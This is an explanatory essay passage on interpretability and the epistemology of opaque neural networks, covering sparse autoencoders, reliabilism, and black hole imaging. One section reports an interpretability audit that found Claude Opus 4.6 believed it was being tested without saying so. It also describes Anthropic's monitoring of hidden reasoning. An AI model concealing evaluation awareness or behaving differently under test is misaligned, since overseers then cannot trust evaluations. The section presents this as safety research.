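The *loss* measures how wrong the network's answer is. g is the gradient of the loss on the test input with respect to the weights, k is the same gradient for the training case, and H describes how steeply the training loss curves in each direction. The formula gives a large value when the training case and the test input both have large gradients for the same weights. To test it, Koh and Liang left out training images one at a time from the training set of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and retrained the network each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

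The approximation assumes that the network would reach nearly the same parameters after the removal, which is often false for larger networks. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom reported in *MAGIC* (2025) that earlier methods' estimates often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Their method comes much closer because it calculates how a small change in each case's weight would have spread through the whole training run. But the calculation retraces the run in its original order, so developers cannot use it if they have deleted the data or the records of the order and random choices.

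### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability aims to describe the network's interior itself, whereas the methods described so far use it for other purposes. Because of superposition, researchers first break the internal activity into features, often with a sparse autoencoder, and then trace the circuits that connect these features to the output.

One can test an autoencoder by replacing the network's original activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. If the autoencoder captured everything that matters, the network would perform as well as before. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. He suspected that many people outside the field did not realise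 this because most articles reported the loss on a scale that made the damage look small.

Later tests replaced more of the network. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a major component of every layer in a language model with interpretable features, and the substitute chose the same next token as the original in about half the cases. A companion article reported that the circuits gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tested. The features also vary with the autoencoder's random starting values. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same activity of the same model, shared only about 30% of them, which makes it doubtful that the features are the network's own parts. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions a feature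 labelled "God" by researchers that could also respond to awe-inspiring text, or text with no logical connection to God.

Small networks have fared better. The account of the network that adds on a circle, for instance, passed a similar test.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on the original units too early. He reports that 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 become easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to its architecture. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a unit's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are still unexplained. One famous unit seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both.

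Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the audits of Qwen3-32B are preliminary. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of a language model's units as interpretable, but *I Can See Everything* cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata acknowledges that the share also depends on what counts as a single job. His results could make inspection much easier, because engineers could study a network directly instead of an imperfect substitute. They would still have to work out how the units combine. In the nine-number network, even exact descriptions of h1 and h2 do not include the rule "both or neither".

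### Putting internal activity into words

Another approach is to train a language model to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns a list of internal values into text, and the other tries to recover the values from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

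Nothing in this training explicitly rewards a true description. For the red box, the small network's internal values are h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The first copy might write "exactly one property is present", and the second might turn this back into 1 and 0. But if the first copy wrote "the object is expensive" every time it received these values, the second could learn to recover them just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts nevertheless became more informative during training in all three models they examined. When they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they corroborated such findings with independent methods. In an automated test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with access to the descriptions did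 better than those without.

Two leading research groups have given up a complete account of a model's mechanisms as their main goal. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The Anthropic team had long tried to break networks down into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable.

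Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations. Lindsey considers this monitoring urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may miss that reasoning. But he does not think the tools are reliable enough yet to be the main safeguard. An engineer who reads that a model "believes it is being tested" therefore still needs other evidence, for example from changing the relevant internal values and observing whether the model behaves differently.

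## Can an output be justified without transparency?

Doctors and scientists use large networks whose workings nobody can fully explain. Whether these users are entitled to believe the outputs depends on what counts as a justification. The IPO definition requires justifications for an algorithm's input, procedure and output, but it does not specify what kind of justification is sufficient.

### Inside and outside the algorithm

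Someone who recognises a friend across the street usually has no idea how the brain identifies faces, but few people would call the belief unjustified. According to *reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot describe that process.

Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations. If checking every step were the only way to justify a result, scientists would not be justified in believing most of their simulation results. Mathematicians once faced a similar problem because they could not check a statement about all natural numbers one number at a time. They rely instead on general methods such as induction. For simulations, Durán and Formanek propose *computational reliabilism*, on which a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational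 process. They name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, tests of whether results hold when the model is changed, the past successes and failures of the methods, and expert knowledge.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the view to algorithms in general and contrasts two ways of justifying an output:

- **Transparency.** A person is justified in believing an output if somebody shows how the algorithm arrived at it and the person has reasons to accept that account. This justification is *internal* to the algorithm.
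- **Computational reliabilism.** A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. This justification is *external*, because it rests on how people built, tested and used the algorithm.

Durán understands reliability as a propensity. A reliable algorithm *would* usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that never come up. A good test result is therefore only evidence of reliability. Durán sorts such evidence into three types of *reliability indicator*.

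Technical performance includes accuracy, data quality and error handling. Scientific practice concerns whether the algorithm properly uses established concepts and theories. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that links drugs, genes and diseases. Researchers used it to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán argues that if a program had found the same drug purely by analysing data, researchers would have needed clinical trials and other medical knowledge before believing it. The third type is social and includes debate and replication. After the announcement, other doctors warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against viruses such as herpes, and BenevolentAI's researchers accepted limits on when to rely on the system.

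Durán does not explain how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, which makes the theory hard to apply. Two hospitals could agree on all the evidence about a classifier and still disagree about whether it is reliable. They might both be right, because a classifier can be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best diagnoses.

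Wu and Zhang's criminality classifier shows why Durán thinks accuracy is not enough to justify an output. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was not just an effect of memorising the photographs. But no theory of crime connects a person's face with criminality. Durán adds that transparency could not have helped, because it would be circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it. This goes too far, because the proof for Euclid's algorithm also justifies an answer by the steps that lead to it, and it is not circular. The proof has a reason for each step, which is missing for the steps of the face network.

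### An opaque algorithm with a justified output

Suppose a dermatologist uses a well-tested classifier on photographs of moles. She can see the photograph, and if reliability justifies outputs, she is also justified in believing the label. But she cannot learn from the classifier's good record how the network gets from the photograph to the label. She therefore has no justification for the procedure, so the classifier is opaque to her under the IPO definition.

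| Algorithm and user | Procedure clause | Output clause, if transparency justifies | Output clause, if reliability justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested mole classifier, user does not know how it works | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Criminality classifier, user knows how it works | Met | Met | Not met |
| Euclid's algorithm, user knows the proof | Met | Met | Met |

The mole classifier is opaque on either theory of justification. The criminality classifier is transparent on the first theory and opaque on the second.

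If all opacity is a lack of justification for the output, as Durán claims, the mole classifier would not be opaque to the dermatologist, although she has no idea how it works. "Opaque" would then mean little more than "unreliable". Durán and Formanek earlier held that people can be justified in believing the results of a process that remains opaque, which fits the ordinary use of the word much better.

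The IPO definition can express this position in words, but the position is hard to capture in Kubyshkina and Petrolo's 2022 logic. In that logic, an agent believes a statement only if it holds under every way of trusting as much of the evidence as possible. Suppose the classifier is right 97% of the time and the dermatologist has a thousand labels. Each label is evidence about one mole, and the classifier's record is evidence that makes her practically certain at least one label is wrong. She cannot trust the record and all the labels together, but she can trust the record and any 999 of them, and then the remaining label must be wrong. Since this could be any of the thousand, she believes none of them, and the output clause fails for every patient.

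Philosophers call this problem the preface paradox, after an author who believes every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that some must be false. To represent reliabilist justification, the logic would need an operator that allows a small chance of error, perhaps a probabilistic one.

### Reliable at what, and for whom?

An algorithm whose outputs are usually true can still produce one kind of output that is usually false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 moles are cancerous, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the cancerous moles and 95% of the harmless ones. It labels 95 of the cancerous moles "cancerous", but also 495 of the harmless ones. Only 95 of these 590 labels, or about 16%, are true. A doctor who believes a "cancerous" label is therefore probably wrong, even though the algorithm is right 95% of the time. Computational reliabilism therefore has to assess each kind of output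 separately.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that reliability also depends on the user. In their example, a robot helps police explore dangerous buildings. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that a door is certainly there, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. One user's way of forming beliefs may therefore be reliable when another's is not, even though both use the same program. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required level of reliability rises with the moral stakes.

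They add that computational reliabilism is less external than it sounds, because Durán and Formanek expect people to give reasons for thinking a process is reliable. These reasons lie outside the algorithm, but a user must have access to them. Most users cannot test a classifier themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent institutions to certify such systems. The dermatologist could then justify her reliance on the labels by pointing to a certificate, even if she knew nothing about the procedure.

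### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys objected in a 2020 talk that reliabilism is based on how often errors occur, regardless of how bad they are. A face-recognition program might identify the right suspect thousands of times and then place an innocent person at a crime scene. That mistake would hardly change its error rate, but Humphreys thought one sufficiently egregious error could be enough for us to stop regarding a system as a source of knowledge.

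Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, calls this a serious challenge. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software was reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, but on Ariane 5 a number became too large for the space available to store it.

Durán replies that such an error should lead people to look for the reliability indicator that failed. He proposes four conditions for deciding what to do next:

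- **Bad luck.** If the error does not recur when somebody runs the algorithm again under similar conditions, it may have been a random fault, and the algorithm can still count as reliable.
- **Changed circumstances.** If a face-recognition program fails because people have started to wear masks, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or the developers adapt the program.
- **A better indicator.** If somebody finds a better way of judging the algorithm's reliability, users must adopt it and may have to give up their earlier verdict.
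- **Social scrutiny.** If nobody thought of the relevant indicator, experts may override the verdict through debate and further checks.

The first condition is of little use for classifiers. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same label every time it receives the same photograph, so nearly all its errors recur. Accepting the last condition concedes a good deal to Humphreys. Durán illustrates it with NarxCare, a program that wrongly flagged a patient as a drug abuser because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Doctors could have found the mistake by checking her medical history. Durán wants them to check only critical outputs, since checking every one would defeat the purpose of the program. For critical outputs, however, the justification would come from the check and no longer from the program's reliability alone.

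Durán also suspects that Humphreys demands more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide. This is fair if the objection is only that serious errors are possible. But a single error can reveal something about how the algorithm works. In a well-known example, a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. One husky in the snow, labelled "wolf", would barely affect the classifier's score, but it would be good evidence that the classifier will fail on many other photographs. Durán can accept this evidence because he defines reliability by what an algorithm *would* do, whereas someone who defines it by past frequency cannot easily accept it.

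### Justified but lucky

Eva Schmidt (not Blatt's co-author Michael Schmidt) and colleagues use a breast cancer case to argue that opacity undermines doctors' knowledge. A doctor relies on an opaque system to predict whether a patient's cancer will return. The system is reliable and its prediction is true. But such systems sometimes malfunction, the doctor cannot check the prediction, and a mistake would be grave. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the doctor is lucky to be right.

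They base this on the *safety condition*, under which a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false. In their version, what could easily have happened depends on the doctor's perspective. A lottery shows why high reliability may not satisfy such a condition. Someone who holds one of a million tickets has excellent grounds for believing it will lose, but many philosophers deny that the ticket holder knows this before the draw.

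A reliabilist can accept this argument and still hold that the doctor's belief is justified, which is all that the output clause of the IPO definition requires. The objection matters more to anyone who thinks that doctors should *know* what they tell their patients. But the objection then seems to apply to many ordinary medical tests too, because a doctor who reads a laboratory report usually cannot check that the machine was working. Transparency would help only if it let the doctor recognise a malfunction, which a list of a billion weights would not do.

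### Evidence about the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks that opacity is not what limits scientists' understanding. As Doboszewski and Elder (2026) explain in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, she blames *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon. The mole classifier and the criminality classifier may be equally opaque, but biopsies have shown that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, while no comparable evidence relates facial features to crime. (Facchini and Termine's link opacity is different, because it concerns what the system itself reveals about causes.)

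This explains the contrast between the two classifiers better than any difference in their transparency does. But opacity can make it hard to tell whether the evidence applies to a network. Dermatologists may have excellent evidence about the colour and shape of moles, while the network relies on something else in the photographs, as the wolf classifier relied on snow. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network or test it on altered photographs.

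In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) doubts that people should demand interpretability. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that interpretability is usually a means to some other end, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. Those who treat it as the goal may overlook other ways of achieving these ends. For instance, an auditor can check whether a bank's classifier discriminates by comparing its errors for different groups, without knowing how it works. *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly treats the opacity of medical models as a problem only insofar as it may prevent them from working in new settings, or doctors from making good decisions with them.

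The formal definitions of opacity partly address Krishnan's complaint about meaning, because each is fairly precise. But a bank or a hospital still has to decide which definition to apply, which requires asking what the transparency is for, as Krishnan recommends.

### Reasons for the decision

Some philosophers argue that people affected by a decision need to know why it is correct, and that this is different from knowing how the algorithm reached it. An algorithm often uses a *proxy*, a quantity that tends to accompany what matters. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. A full account of how the program predicted costs would not have shown whether cost was a good measure of need.

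The proposed alternative is to add a second model that generates arguments for the first one's recommendation. Suppose a system recommends palliative care, partly because of a patient's ethnic background, and the doctor would have chosen chemotherapy. Learning that ethnicity influenced the recommendation would not help her. But she might change her mind if the second model generated the argument that chemotherapy would spoil the patient's enjoyment of food, which matters more to this patient than a longer life. The argument can be good even if food played no part in the first model's recommendation.

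Under the IPO definition, such an argument can justify the output while the procedure remains opaque. Unlike a good track record, it gives the doctor reasons about this particular patient. This works only if she can tell a good argument from one that merely sounds good. A model that has to produce an argument for every recommendation will also produce arguments for the wrong ones, and a biased lender could give each rejected applicant a plausible reason while applying stricter standards to some groups. Defenders of the proposal therefore want regular audits to check that the reasons are consistent across cases. They also hold that the model must still be reliable.

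*Critical Engagement* defends transparency for a related purpose. It argues that doctors should treat AI models somewhat like colleagues, assessing the reasons for a judgement and revising their own views where necessary. Over time this could make them better doctors, whereas a doctor who just accepts reliable labels may learn very little. But this benefit depends on how faithfully the stated reasons reflect what the model computed, and many explanation methods are not very faithful. If the reasons are good but unfaithful, the doctor can still learn about medicine from them, though not about the model.

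### Human minds are opaque too

Søgaard imagines a doctor who may be diagnosing sleep apnoea by bushy eyebrows without realising it. This doctor is at least as hard to inspect as a neural network. If we trust human experts without knowing how their minds work, it seems unfair to demand more transparency from machines.

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen holds that science depends on trust between researchers, and that a researcher who classifies data with an opaque program cannot take responsibility for the choices made in the process. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that human classifiers cannot guarantee that they considered only relevant features either. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to deposits on a brain scan and mention her training and record. Other scientists accept this as a justification, although it is not a complete account of what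 happened in her mind. Peters argues that if trust required a complete account, nobody could trust any scientist.

Peters asks for more than accuracy. He also wants developers to monitor their models, work with scientific experts and provide sufficiently faithful explanations. They can test an explanation by masking the features it highlights and checking whether the model performs worse, or by comparing several explanation methods. The neuroradiologist's justification likewise includes more than her record, because her colleagues can also examine the deposits.

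The comparison shows that a justification need not include every step of the process, but not that the same track record should inspire the same trust in a person and a machine. People have long experience of how human experts go wrong, and would not expect a vet to identify wolves by the snow. A classifier may fail in ways its users do not expect, and if many hospitals use the same model, they all get the same errors. However, a classifier is much easier than a doctor to test on 10,000 cases, or to retest on a case with one feature changed.

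### Opaque methods in black hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder examine whether astronomers can rely on opaque computation. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to observe black holes. Many different images would fit its sparse data, so imaging algorithms fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that the image is smooth. The analysis is slow. The collaboration published its first image of M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, in 2019 from 2017 data, and did not publish an image from the 2018 data until 2024. Machine learning could speed this up, but the collaboration has not yet used it in its official imaging publications.

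Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
3. Researchers test the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
4. The results agree with those of independent methods.

They consider the first three enough for further observations of known black holes at a known resolution, but they think new conditions, such as higher resolutions, also require the fourth.

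A search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope archive illustrates the first three conditions. Volunteers identified 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train an automatic classifier. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and the researchers confirmed 1,701 of them. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the classifier's opacity does not undermine judgements about its reliability. However, the figures support trusting the classifier together with the researchers' review, rather than the classifier alone, because almost a third of its finds did not pass that review.

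The output of PRIMO, a method that produced an image of M87* about twice as sharp as the original, is less well justified. PRIMO used 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes to learn which fine details usually accompany the coarser structures that the telescopes can observe. The extra details therefore come partly from the simulations, and no independent observation can yet confirm them. PRIMO also relies on an estimate of the black hole's mass that draws on the earlier images, so its agreement with those images is not fully independent evidence. Doboszewski and Elder advise against trusting conclusions that depend on the extra sharpness.

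They see little need for explainable machine learning in this field as long as astronomers can establish reliability in other ways. They are optimistic about other sciences too, since black holes are a particularly difficult case. But astronomers can usually wait for a second method to confirm a result, and a mistaken image is unlikely to harm anyone. A doctor may have to act before a result can be confirmed, and a mistake may harm the patient.

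The opacity that worries Doboszewski and Elder most comes from simulations, not machine learning. Astronomers interpret the images using simulations of hot gas around black holes. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, they compared such simulations with eleven facts drawn from observations. No simulation matched all eleven, although six seemed to succeed until the researchers ran them for longer. The astronomers cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the numerical methods are at fault. They could show that the simulations are inadequate just by comparing them with observations, but to correct them, they need to understand how each assumption affects the result.
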